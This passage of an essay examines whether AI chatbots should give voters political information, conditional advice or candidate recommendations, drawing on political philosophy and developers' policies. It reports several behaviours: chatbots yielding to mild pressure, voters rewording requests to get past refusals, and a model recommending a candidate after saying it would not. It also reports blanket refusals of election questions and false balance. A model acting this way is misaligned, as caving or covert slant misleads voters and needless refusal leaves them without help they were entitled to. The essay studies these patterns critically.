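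Some evidence supports Tocqueville. *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) compared the voting records of people who had served on American juries. Those whose criminal jury reached a verdict were more likely to vote in later elections than those whose jury deadlocked, who were dismissed during the trial, or who served only as alternates. Higher turnout doesn't show that jurors became better at political judgment, though, and Brennan could reply that the biased partisans he calls "hooligans" also vote.

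A jury also differs from an ordinary election in ways that help Brennan's case. Jurors hear both sides, have to persuade eleven strangers, and know that their verdict will decide whether a particular person goes to prison. A voter has one vote among millions and need not explain it to anyone. If people learn from responsibility and from arguing with others, voting alone does not teach them much, which Pateman's emphasis on the workplace also suggests. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that chooses a candidate for a voter takes away less practice than one that attends a tenants' meeting in her place.

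In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Andrew Sorota, who works on democratic innovation at the Office of Eric Schmidt, compares civic agency to a muscle that weakens without use. His first example is that many Soviet citizens struggled with open debate when it returned in the 1980s. But they had lived under a state that punished dissent, which does far more than deprive people of practice. His second example is closer to delegating judgment to AI. Dutch officials used automated systems to track welfare benefits, and more than 20,000 families faced false accusations of fraud. Sorota argues that in systems like this, the clerk who could overrule the computer seldom does, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because the clerk has forgotten how.

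Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, argues that practical judgment exists only while people exercise it, so delegating it destroys it. This seems too strong. A person who takes a lawyer's advice on her lease can still judge whether the advice makes sense. Giovanola limits the danger to people who delegate *systematically*, which is more believable. A voter who asks for help with the judicial races on a long ballot but thinks hard about the mayoral race is still exercising judgment.

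### Borrowed verdicts before chatbots

Long before chatbots, voters relied on the judgments of parties, unions, newspapers and friends who followed local politics. Samuel Popkin defended the practice in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), arguing that people make sensible use of small clues. For example, when President Ford bit into a tamale with the husk still on in San Antonio in 1976, Mexican-American voters could infer something about how well he knew them.

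In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia tested whether such shortcuts work. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance, some backed by the insurance industry and some by its opponents. An exit poll asked voters what they knew about the proposals and whether they knew where the industry stood. Voters who knew few details but did know the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither did not.

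This is a good reply to the third step because it compares using a chatbot with what voters would otherwise do. In a county assessor's race, they would usually follow a party label, guess or leave the line blank rather than spend an evening reading manifestos. Rikki Powers in Baltimore is an exception, because Claude's summaries replaced many hours of his own work. Diligent voters like him therefore stand to lose much more practice than people who never did the work. Some people in that second group may think about an election for the first time because a chatbot made it easy.

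But unlike a person who simply accepts a name, Lupia's voters knew what the insurance companies wanted, compared it with what they wanted themselves, and often voted the other way. An endorsement from a teachers' union is useful even to someone who dislikes the union. It saves her the reading, but she still makes a small judgment about the source.

Sorota fears that people will skip even this. He cites a Pew study in which Google users who saw an AI summary opened far fewer links and often ended their search there. That shows they read less, but not that they judged less, since someone who only wanted a date had no reason to read on. Giovanola adds that people tend to defer to automated outputs even when they have contrary evidence, and put less effort into questioning how a language model frames an issue. She thinks this depends on design. A chatbot could ask questions before giving conclusions,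 point out the user's assumptions, and present the strongest version of each side. The evidence on whether people who use chatbots know less or vote less comes later.

### How an AI adviser differs from a union or a friend

The comparison with older shortcuts works only if an AI system is enough like the older advisers. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that a listener can learn from an adviser who shares her interests. She can also learn from one who doesn't, provided that lying carries a penalty or she has a good chance of detecting the lie.

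**Accountability.** A union that endorses a candidate who then cuts its members' pensions has to answer to those members. Its endorsement is public, so rivals can attack it and journalists can look it up years later. A chatbot's recommendation appears in a private conversation. Its company can face lawsuits or lose customers for bad behaviour, but only if someone notices, and a user who receives one slightly slanted answer has nothing to compare it with. Lazar and Manuali observe that people who summarise public opinion can answer for their mistakes, while a language model cannot. A friend's advice is also private, but the friend will still be around to answer for it.

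The friend also belongs to the community. He pays the same taxes and may have children at the same school, so bad advice about the school board would harm him too. Lechterman counted the machine's position outside society in its favour, since an outsider cannot act as anyone's superior. In an adviser, that position is a drawback, because an outsider has nothing at stake. Sorota makes the related point that people want others to recognise them as equals whose voice counts, and a system that merely optimises can neither respect nor insult them.

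I would not give this too much weight. A model can describe how the congestion charge looks to a shopkeeper, a bus passenger and a parent, probably better than the nurse's neighbour can, and Arendt's method requires such descriptions. A model cannot bring the nurse together with people to whom she has to justify herself, but her neighbour rarely does either.

Chatbots seem to make it easier for users to contest the reasons behind a political judgment than most of the sources they would replace. Readers can't argue with a newspaper endorsement, and users of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's online voting guide, can see how it calculates their results but can't discuss them with it. A chatbot's user can ask for its reasons, object to its answer, and request the case for the other candidate.

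One difficulty is that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its recommendation, so a user can rebut them all without addressing the actual cause. Another is that the model may give way too easily. Giovanola describes how developers train models to seem helpful, which leads the models to accept a user's premises instead of challenging them. If a model changes its answer under mild pressure, as Claude did with Mia Taylor, it hasn't been persuaded, and the user learns little from winning the argument.

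### Shared errors and the influence of a few companies

The older advisers also disagreed with one another. One household took the union's advice and the next took the chamber of commerce's, so the advisers' mistakes did not all favor the same side. Lazar and Manuali expect human biases to cancel out this way over enough cases, while a single model's biases affect everything people use it for. They ask what would happen to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities, if language models replaced citizens.

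In a hypothetical town, 101 voters have to choose between two candidates for treasurer, one of whom is plainly better. Each voter, deciding independently, has a 60% chance of picking the better one. Then an adviser becomes available that is right 80% of the time.

| How the 101 voters decide | Chance that one voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 60% | 98% |
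| 20 follow the adviser, 81 decide independently | 80% for followers, 60% for others | 87% |
| All follow the adviser | 80% | 80% |
| All follow one of five such advisers, in equal or nearly equal groups, and the advisers err independently | 80% | 94% |

Each voter who follows the adviser is more likely to choose correctly than before, but the majority is less likely to. When voters decide separately, most of their mistakes cancel out, so the majority is almost always right. When they all follow one adviser, the majority is wrong whenever the adviser is, which is one time in five. Competition between advisers solves most of this problem, but only if their errors are independent, and models that different companies train on similar text in similar ways may well make similar mistakes. Giovanola cites research in which the outputs of similarly tuned models converged, and the agents' opinions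 on Habermolt seem to have converged too.

The example makes ordinary elections look better than they are. Real voters are not independent, because millions of them watch the same television and follow the same party leaders, and many elections have no candidate who is better by everyone's standards. Conditional advice also recommends different candidates to different people. But if a model is wrong about a party's housing policy, it will misdirect everyone who cares about housing, whatever else they believe.

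The size of the electorate also matters. In a national electorate with the same 60% and 80% figures, the independent voters would outvote a mistaken adviser's followers as long as fewer than one person in six followed it. In surveys so far, the share of people who have even asked a chatbot for help in choosing is well below that, so shared errors are mostly a future danger, except in close races.

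An adviser can be accurate and still have political influence. Whoever trains a popular model helps decide which issues it raises first and what counts as a moderate position, even if nobody at the company means to favour a party. Giovanola calls this a problem of unelected political power, and notes that the institutions meant to restrain such companies increasingly depend on them. Newspaper owners and broadcasters have had comparable power, which democracies managed through competition, ownership limits and rules on impartiality. Those remedies relied on everybody being able to see what was printed or broadcast. An outsider would need to collect thousands of a chatbot's private answers, or run thousands of tests, to find out which way it leans.

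### Whether people can authorise what they do not understand

Another argument for leaving political judgment to citizens applies even if exercising it doesn't make them wiser. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, compares a society to an employer with an assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can fairly feel wronged, even if she would have chosen the same furniture. Slater also imagines Landru, an AI system that draws on data about the whole population and writes better laws than any parliament. Politicians begin to copy its proposals, and eventually the public votes to let it decide everything. The laws are good, and people would approve of them if they understood them. But no one has authorised the individual laws, and Slater thinks such a society has stopped governing itself.

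Slater argues that people are responsible for a decision only if they can understand at least something of its content and the reasons for it, so the public cannot authorise the output of a system that nobody can explain. He would have the system explain its proposals in terms that at least some people can follow and pass on to others, and let the public vote on them regularly. Sorota does not think explanation is enough and writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Slater's position is similar in that he requires a vote as well as an explanation.

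One objection, which also arises with AI proxies, is that voters already authorise governments without knowing much. Slater accepts that the amount of detail voters need varies, and declines to say exactly how much is enough. His argument also concerns laws made for a whole public, so it applies only indirectly to one person's ballot. A voter who marks the name a chatbot gave her has cast her own valid vote, but if her only reason is that the chatbot told her to, she has authorised very little. If she has a sentence or two of reasons that she accepts, she is in the same position as most voters. The argument therefore counts much more against bare recommendations and unsupervised AI proxies than against conditional advice with reasons.

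In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued over giving AI much broader authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control. Mills also cited interviews in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had favoured turning life-critical decisions over to AI, while saying that people would want to stay in charge of many others. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs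 society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Voting advice is hard to place within Amodei's distinction, because filling in one ballot looks like a task, but a model that did it for most of the electorate would be helping to govern.

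### Harm to the voter and harm to the public

The invented town shows that a practice can help each person who adopts it and still harm the public. A practice can also harm a person without harming the public. A single citizen who stops thinking about politics may become duller, but this will not change the election result.

If the harm from delegating political judgment falls on the voter herself, she is entitled to accept it. Adults may choose to spend their evenings on music rather than zoning law, and a chatbot that refused to help for the good of her character would be treating her as a pupil. Concern for her development can justify at most an offer she can turn down, such as going through the arguments before recommending a candidate.

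A voter's consent does not settle the matter if the harm falls on other people. Each voter saves time by asking a chatbot and has almost no effect on the overall diversity of opinion, so each has reason to ask, just as each voter in Downs's theory has reason to stay uninformed. Appeals to civic duty will not change this much, and it would be unfair to blame a tired parent for asking. Regulation could do more, for example by requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their models or to make it easy for users to switch to another one. Requiring chatbots to refuse all voting recommendations would also work, but people with no better source would lose the advice.

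None of these writers objects to chatbots giving political information. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but want them to help people find information and to translate or simplify it for citizens who struggle with the national language. Cosmos Institute doubts that any AI system can form citizens, but still sees a use for one that puts a council's planning document into language residents can understand, so that they can go to the meeting and argue about it.

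## The case for explaining politics without taking sides

Most critics of delegating political judgment to AI can accept an information-only rule, under which a model gives political information to anyone who asks and leaves judgments, including the choice of a candidate, to the user. A person can support this rule because she doubts that a company's model should give political advice, even if she doesn't believe that such advice makes citizens worse at judging.

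### Reasons for a model to hold back

The companies mostly appeal to the user's freedom to decide. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) calls ChatGPT a tool for developing one's own perspective, and says the company designs the model not to nudge people by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) likewise says the company wants answers that help users reach their own conclusions.

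Respect for a voter's freedom rules out hidden steering, and probably opinions she never asked for, but it doesn't show that a model must withhold an opinion from someone who wants one. A voter who asks for an opinion, hears it and disagrees is as free as she was before. If she instead asks what a rent cap would do and the reply leaves out the main argument against it, she is less free, because she then decides with less information than she thinks she has.

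Another reason is that nobody elected the people who train chatbots. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't train models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The historian Jill Lepore has made a related complaint about the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which describes the model's values. According to AI Productivity's summary of her essay, a small team at one company wrote the constitution, and nobody voted on it or ratified it.

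Many newspapers endorse candidates, though they have no mandate either. They do so under their own names, and many readers know a paper's politics when they buy it. By contrast, someone who started using a chatbot to fix spreadsheets did not choose it for political advice, and may know nothing of the company's political interests. In *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude*, a report for the Hungarian news site 444, Urfi (2026) points out that Anthropic spends considerable sums supporting candidates it likes while its chatbot is supposed to inform people impartially. If Claude recommended one of those candidates, a voter could not tell whether the advice was based on her values or the company's.

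Restraint also helps a chatbot keep the trust of people who disagree with each other. A Republican who sees a chatbot recommend a Democrat may stop believing what it tells him about his polling station's opening hours. Anthropic said in 2025 that it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It had commercial reasons to say so, because the Trump administration was then stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). A self-interested motive doesn't make the rule a bad one, but if a company is neutral partly to please the government, its idea of neutrality may change when the government changes.

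The strongest reason to explain politics without taking sides is that a single model can reach so many voters. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites surveys in which half of American adults now use chatbots. In a hypothetical state where 4 million people vote, 3% of them, or 120,000, ask the same model whom to choose. If a slight lean in its answers moves one in twenty of them from one candidate to the other, 6,000 people change their votes and the margin shifts by 12,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That would matter only in a close race, but no columnist or union official could shift that many votes without anybody noticing.

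This argument holds even if the company has good motives and voters aren't gullible. But it counts more against a model's own opinions than against conditional advice, which suggests different candidates to people with different values.

### Civil servants, librarians and teachers

Some people whose work is to inform the public already keep their politics out of it. British civil servants must be impartial between parties because they have to serve whichever one wins. In the United States, the Hatch Act restricts the partisan activities of federal employees. These rules exist partly because citizens can't switch to another tax office, and its officials have the power of the state. A chatbot has no such power, and its users can switch to a competitor.

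Civil servants are also a doubtful model for the information-only rule because they give advice, though only to ministers and in private. An official who dislikes a minister's housing policy should still tell the minister which version of it would work best. An AI system that treated its user as the official treats the minister would be giving conditional advice.

Librarians are a better comparison. The American Library Association asks them, in its code of ethics, to keep their personal convictions separate from their professional duties, so a librarian who gets a question about abortion law should find good books from several sides, whatever she thinks of them. This is fairly easy because other people wrote the books and put their names on the covers. A chatbot writes its own summary in one voice, so readers can't see where one author's view ends and another's begins, and links to sources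 help only those who open them.

Teachers, like chatbots, explain things in their own words. In England, the law forbids schools to promote partisan political views. German teachers follow the Beutelsbach Consensus of 1976, which asks them not to overwhelm pupils with an opinion, and to present as controversial whatever scholars and politicians dispute. But pupils are children, they have to attend, and the teacher marks their work. None of this is true of an adult using a chatbot. On the other hand, a teacher has perhaps thirty pupils at a time, and their parents will complain if the lessons turn into campaigning. A popular chatbot has millions of users, who each see only their own conversation.

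The Beutelsbach Consensus also asks teachers to help pupils work out where their own interests lie, which requires more than staying silent. Germany's federal agency for civic education, which has to stay neutral, publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that matches voters with parties based on the voters' own answers. The agency evidently doesn't consider this taking sides.

Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published in January 2026 that Claude should generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. A dentist, for example, doesn't tell patients what she thinks of the governor, but she does give firm advice about their teeth, which is what they came for. A voter who uploads a photo of her ballot has come for help with politics. The comparison is a good argument against volunteering political opinions, but it does little to settle how Claude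 should respond when a user asks for one.

### What the developers' rules allow

A model can avoid taking sides by refusing to discuss a subject. In 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot to make it decline election questions and suggest a web search instead. A model can also explain the subject without giving a conclusion. If a user asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre, the model would describe the charge, its likely effects and the arguments on each side, and let the user decide. A more permissive rule lets the model give its opinion if the user presses for one.

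OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, reports that the 2025 version treated refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists rules that no topic is off limits outside the safety restrictions, and that the model should assume an objective point of view but present perspectives from any part of the spectrum.

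Objectivity is a default in this system, so a user can change it. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI says that the model may adjust some defaults, such as tone, by reading the situation, but that only an explicit instruction can override others. Objectivity is in the second group, so that answers don't drift towards a user's politics unless the user asks. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. That promise covers OpenAI's own products, but a business that builds a service on an OpenAI model can give it a point of view.

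OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for the user's. The model may help a person reflect, but should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. This would rule out more ambitious AI proxies. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples are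 too easy to guide a model through difficult cases.

OpenAI's election policy also bans political advertising in ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may still use the products for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. In the policy, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's political behaviour as "objective by default, with the user in control". These two aims can conflict when a user wants a recommendation. If users can override the default, that suggests they could get a recommendation by explicitly asking for one.

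The constitution leaves a similar gap, because its guidance on "unsolicited" political opinions does not settle what Claude should do when a user asks for one. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards balanced information, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude may change these defaults within limits. Anthropic also tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Neither company, then, has written a strict information-only rule. Both have their models start by explaining without drawing a conclusion, and let users change that to some extent.

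The other large developers have published less detail. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to set out both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. xAI publishes instructions it gives its chatbot Grok. In July 2025 these included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI deleted it within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. A company can change how its chatbot talks about politics for all users at once, and few of them will read the instructions.

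### Three requests under the rule

#### Whether a new citizen may vote

A woman who took her oath of citizenship in September asks whether she can vote in the American midterms in November. She can if she is at least 18 and meets her state's other requirements. A helpful response starts with that answer, followed by a question about which state she lives in. Becoming a citizen usually doesn't register her to vote, so she needs to know her state's registration deadline. Some states set it 30 days before the election, while others let people register on election day. She also needs to know which documents to bring, where to vote, and where to confirm all this with an official source.

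The model should check that she has taken the oath before it answers yes. A non-citizen who votes in a federal election commits a crime and may face deportation, even if her citizenship ceremony is a month away.

She needs accuracy here, not balance. American politicians argue fiercely about citizenship checks, but she asked about her own rights, and presenting both sides of that argument would only make her doubt them. The companies have worked on accuracy. OpenAI now takes American voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local election officials, and adds links to official sources. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Claude would use the same organisation's database.

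A model's training data may be out of date. In tests that Anthropic described in April, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. They answered the rest from their training data, which is unreliable for questions about deadlines.

In *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Andrew Friedman proposes that governments and AI companies work together on questions like where to vote. He cites Nigeria's 2023 election, when the civil society group Yiaga Africa built a chatbot that told voters where their polling stations were, because many stations were new or had moved. Under Friedman's rule, which is stricter than most, the partnerships would cover incumbents' voting records but leave out candidates' stances, since people may dispute them. Candidates' positions are harder to report than polling places,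 but a chatbot that omits them isn't neutral, because voters would get a full account of what the incumbent has done and almost nothing about the challenger.

#### What a ballot measure would change

Suppose a city asks its voters to let it borrow $300 million for affordable housing and repay the money over 30 years from a property tax. A helpful answer to a question about the measure begins with what a yes vote and a no vote would each do. This isn't always obvious, because a yes vote keeps an existing law on some measures and repeals one on others.

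It then works out what the proposal would cost the person asking. At 4% interest, the city would repay about $17.3 million a year, or $520 million in all. If the city's taxable property is worth $80 billion, owners would pay about $22 a year per $100,000 of assessed value, or about $108 on a home assessed at $500,000. Tenants would not get a bill, though their landlords might pass on some of the increase.

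The model should then present the arguments and name the people who make them. Supporters may say that the loan will pay for 1,000 homes and opponents that it will pay for 500. The model can explain that the first figure is based on $300,000 of public money per home and the second on $600,000, and report how much recent projects in the city have needed per home. It should also correct false claims, such as a leaflet's claim that the measure raises the sales tax, even if the correction helps one campaign more than the other. Even-handedness means applying the same standard of accuracy to both campaigns, which may not have been equally honest.

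Under the rule, the model stops before saying whether 500 or 1,000 homes are worth $108 a year to this family. That depends on how much they care about other people's housing and how tight their budget is. Critics of neutrality raise the harder question of whether anyone can write even the earlier parts without some judgment.

#### Which candidate to choose

Suppose a voter uploads her ballot and asks which of two candidates for city council she should pick. The model should say briefly that it won't choose for her, then explain what the council controls, what each candidate has done and promised on those matters, and where they differ. Saying only that voting is a personal decision is a poor answer because it gives her none of this information. If the candidates agree about policing and parks but disagree about a new bus lane, the model should start with the bus lane. It should also tell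 her where it found little information. Endorsements are political information too, and often the most useful kind, as Arthur Lupia's study of the California insurance measures suggests.

The rule against taking sides becomes harder to apply once a user describes their politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the blogger tells Claude that he is a centrist liberal who favours building more housing and is wary of government overreach, names three political writers he likes, and then asks about the June 2026 California primary race by race. A model that follows the rule could still report what each candidate has said about housing and government powers. If one candidate agrees with him on everything, he will know whom to vote for from that information alone, and it would be silly for the model to pretend otherwise.

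If instead one candidate is better on housing and the other on civil liberties, the rule makes a difference. A model giving conditional advice would weigh the two issues for the voter and name a candidate, while one limited to information would describe the trade-off and leave the weighing to him. That takes him perhaps a minute, and it is the part of the work the model is worst placed to do, because he has told it what he cares about but not how much.

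### How the rule gives way in use

Voters have easily gotten past refusals, as Mia Taylor did with Claude in Los Angeles and the libertarian Republican did with ChatGPT in Atlanta. Erikson also saw chatbots say they could not give voting advice and then give it.

Both voters changed what they were asking as well as how they worded it. Taylor first asked whom to vote for, which called for an opinion. By the end she was asking how to keep Spencer Pratt out of the mayor's office, which called for a forecast and some strategy. OpenAI lets explicit instructions override its defaults, and Anthropic warns only against unsolicited opinions. Their rules may therefore permit a recommendation at that point, and the refusal at the start may have been the mistake.

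Imperfect training is another explanation. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on their developers' written rules, using other language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average. It scored below that average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did relatively well on presenting varied political opinions. Newer models have replaced these, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but they show that a model can be better at one part of political restraint than at another.

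Refusing to recommend a candidate and then doing so in the next reply is worse than either a firm rule against recommendations or an open policy of conditional advice. Only people who know how to ask get the recommendation, and those who accept the refusal probably include many who know least about politics and chatbots. The refusal can also make the later recommendation look more impartial than it is, because a user who has just heard that the model doesn't take sides may assume that the candidate it names is a factual answer.

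Some users trust these answers a great deal. Robert Siebelink, who chose a candidate for governor of California with Claude's help, told the New York Times, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that it was like having coffee with a political expert who knew all the research. Chris Johnson, the Atlanta Republican, felt lazy and was not sure that everything ChatGPT had told him was correct. The advice Taylor got turned out to make little difference, because Karen Bass and Nithya Raman both went through to the general election and Pratt did not. Taylor could have chosen between the two women on their merits.

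### Whether the rule is paternalistic, and whom it leaves without help

The information-only rule can be seen as paternalistic, because the company decides that an adult who asks a question is better off without an answer its AI system could give. OpenAI's own October text warns against paternalism.

The objection defeats the argument that the rule is good for the user's character, but it has much less force against the other reasons for the rule. A company that won't recommend candidates because it has no mandate, or because millions of people use its model, is limiting its own influence and need not have any view about what is good for the user. A pharmacist who declines to tell customers how to vote doesn't insult them. Users can also get recommendations from newspapers, parties and friends.

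How an AI system declines to give a political judgment matters a great deal. In its March account, OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply provides the plan without first making the user justify the business ethically. Similarly, when a voter asks which candidate to choose, the system should decline in one sentence and then give the facts, without lecturing the voter on the duties of citizenship.

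The objection about people who know little about politics is more serious. Someone who follows politics can use a fair comparison of two candidates to choose between them, but someone who doesn't may be no closer to a decision after reading it. Well-informed friends and relatives will help some of these people, but the rest will have only the comparison. The rule's defenders can't claim that it treats everyone equally just because everyone gets the same comparison.

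Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that users asked where candidates stood more often than whom to vote for. This is limited evidence that the rule frustrates few people, because the analysis covered a week in September, when about half a percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on election day at more than 5%. Most people still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races and on ballot measures, where the problem is therefore greatest.

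Voters have the least information about local and judicial races. Judicial candidates often appear without a party label and say little about how they would rule, and the local newspaper may have closed. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, told the New York Times that it is important to consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. An Astral Codex Ten post similarly argues that AI saves so much time that people who never researched local races might start.

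The model also has the least information about these contests, because developers have less data about local candidates. A voter who knows nothing about two judges will not make a good decision by consulting a model that has almost no information about them, however confident its reply sounds. David Rand, the Cornell professor, addressed this problem in his school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asking who best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely endorsed his choices. But he knew that the video existed and how to use it, and he had friends who could check the result.

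A good information-only answer can do some of this for people who would not think of it. For a judicial race, the model could look up bar association ratings, past rulings and each campaign's donors, and explain plainly what a judge on that court decides. If the record shows that the two candidates differ mainly in experience, it could say so. It could also tell the voter that she can leave that race blank and the rest of her ballot will still count, which many voters don't know.

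Some people will still be unable to choose after all that, and the rule leaves them without the help they asked for. Conditional advice, with its reasons and uncertainties stated, would probably serve them better than a polite refusal. They don't need to know which candidate the model prefers, and the arguments from mandate and reach are strongest against telling them.

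## Whether information can be kept apart from judgment

Explaining a political question always involves some judgment, so a model cannot leave all the judging to the user, as the information-only rule assumes it can. Critics of the rule conclude that a model that seems to stay out of politics is only taking sides less openly. How much this matters depends on how large the remaining slant is and whether anyone can measure it.

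### How judgment enters a summary

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain an immigration bill (an invented one) and gets this reply:

> The bill would let people who entered the country illegally as children, and who have lived here for at least ten years, apply for permanent residence. The government estimates that 600,000 people would qualify. Supporters say the bill would give security to people who grew up here. Opponents say it would encourage more illegal immigration.

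Most readers would call this neutral. The first sentence alone could be changed to read, "The bill would let people whose parents brought them here illegally as children, and who have lived here for at least ten years, apply for permanent residence." Both versions can be true of the same people, but the original makes a reader think of people who broke the law, while the new one makes a reader think of children who had no say in the matter.

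The rest of the summary involves choices too. In a country of 300 million, 600,000 people could also be described as one resident in 500, which sounds like far fewer. The figure comes from the government, and if a group that opposes the bill has estimated 900,000, the model has to decide whether that estimate is good enough to mention. The summary leaves out whether a criminal conviction would disqualify an applicant, which supporters might want to include, and whether successful applicants could later bring in relatives, which opponents might want to include. It also ends with the opponents' view.

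The judgment in the final sentence is the easiest to miss. Researchers can study whether earlier laws of this kind led to more illegal immigration, but the summary presents the claim as a matter of opinion by attributing it to opponents without giving any evidence. Leaving out the evidence would be unfair to the opponents if it clearly supported their claim, and too generous to them if it clearly contradicted it.

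### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderates hold a position too. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Nobody can check whether a system has achieved neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Models also learn from text and human ratings that contain people's biases. And because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, it could be neutral on average and still be slanted in a particular conversation.

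The argument about moderates counts against a model that always recommends a compromise, but a model can describe three positions without adopting the middle one. The argument about silence is stronger, because a chatbot that declines to discuss any candidate helps the incumbent, whose name voters already know.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems people use.

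| Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, even if she asked about her own rights |
| Avoidance | The model says something related without answering | This frustrates users, and a stray fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
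| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The system gives the same answer whoever is asking, and treats comparable topics alike | Users get no personal help, for example in choosing a candidate |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own politics | Users may only hear what they already believe |
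| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases and their sources | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users get contradictory answers, and most models in 2025 leaned the same way |

A developer can't use all eight at once. If a libertarian and a socialist ask about a rent cap, uniform neutrality requires giving them the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires giving them different answers. The information-only rule mostly combines reasonable pluralism with uniform neutrality. Conditional advice is closer to reflective neutrality but need not go as far, because a model can recommend the party that best fits a socialist's values without giving her a socialist's account of the facts.

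To make AI systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, with separate labels for different countries. They leave open who would decide what goes on it.

Even if some judgment gets into every summary, it doesn't follow that chatbots may as well recommend candidates. A user who reads the slightly slanted summary of the immigration bill still learns what the bill does and what each side says about it, so she can support either side. A bare recommendation gives her no reasons to assess. There is also a workable standard short of perfect neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A summary can meet that standard even if it puts one side first,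 but not if it caricatures either side.

### False balance

A model can also mislead by treating every side equally, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". In a small test, they asked four models about statements based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Newer models have replaced all four, and GPT-4o sorted the answers, with 75% agreement in a human check of a sample. Still, a model that has learned not to take sides may apparently decline to take one even on whether people have basic rights.

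In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) describes a more recent case, a Washington Post test of six chatbots. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, only Google's Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the American economy. Gemini was also by far the most balanced chatbot in the test, apparently because it presented two sides almost regardless of the question.

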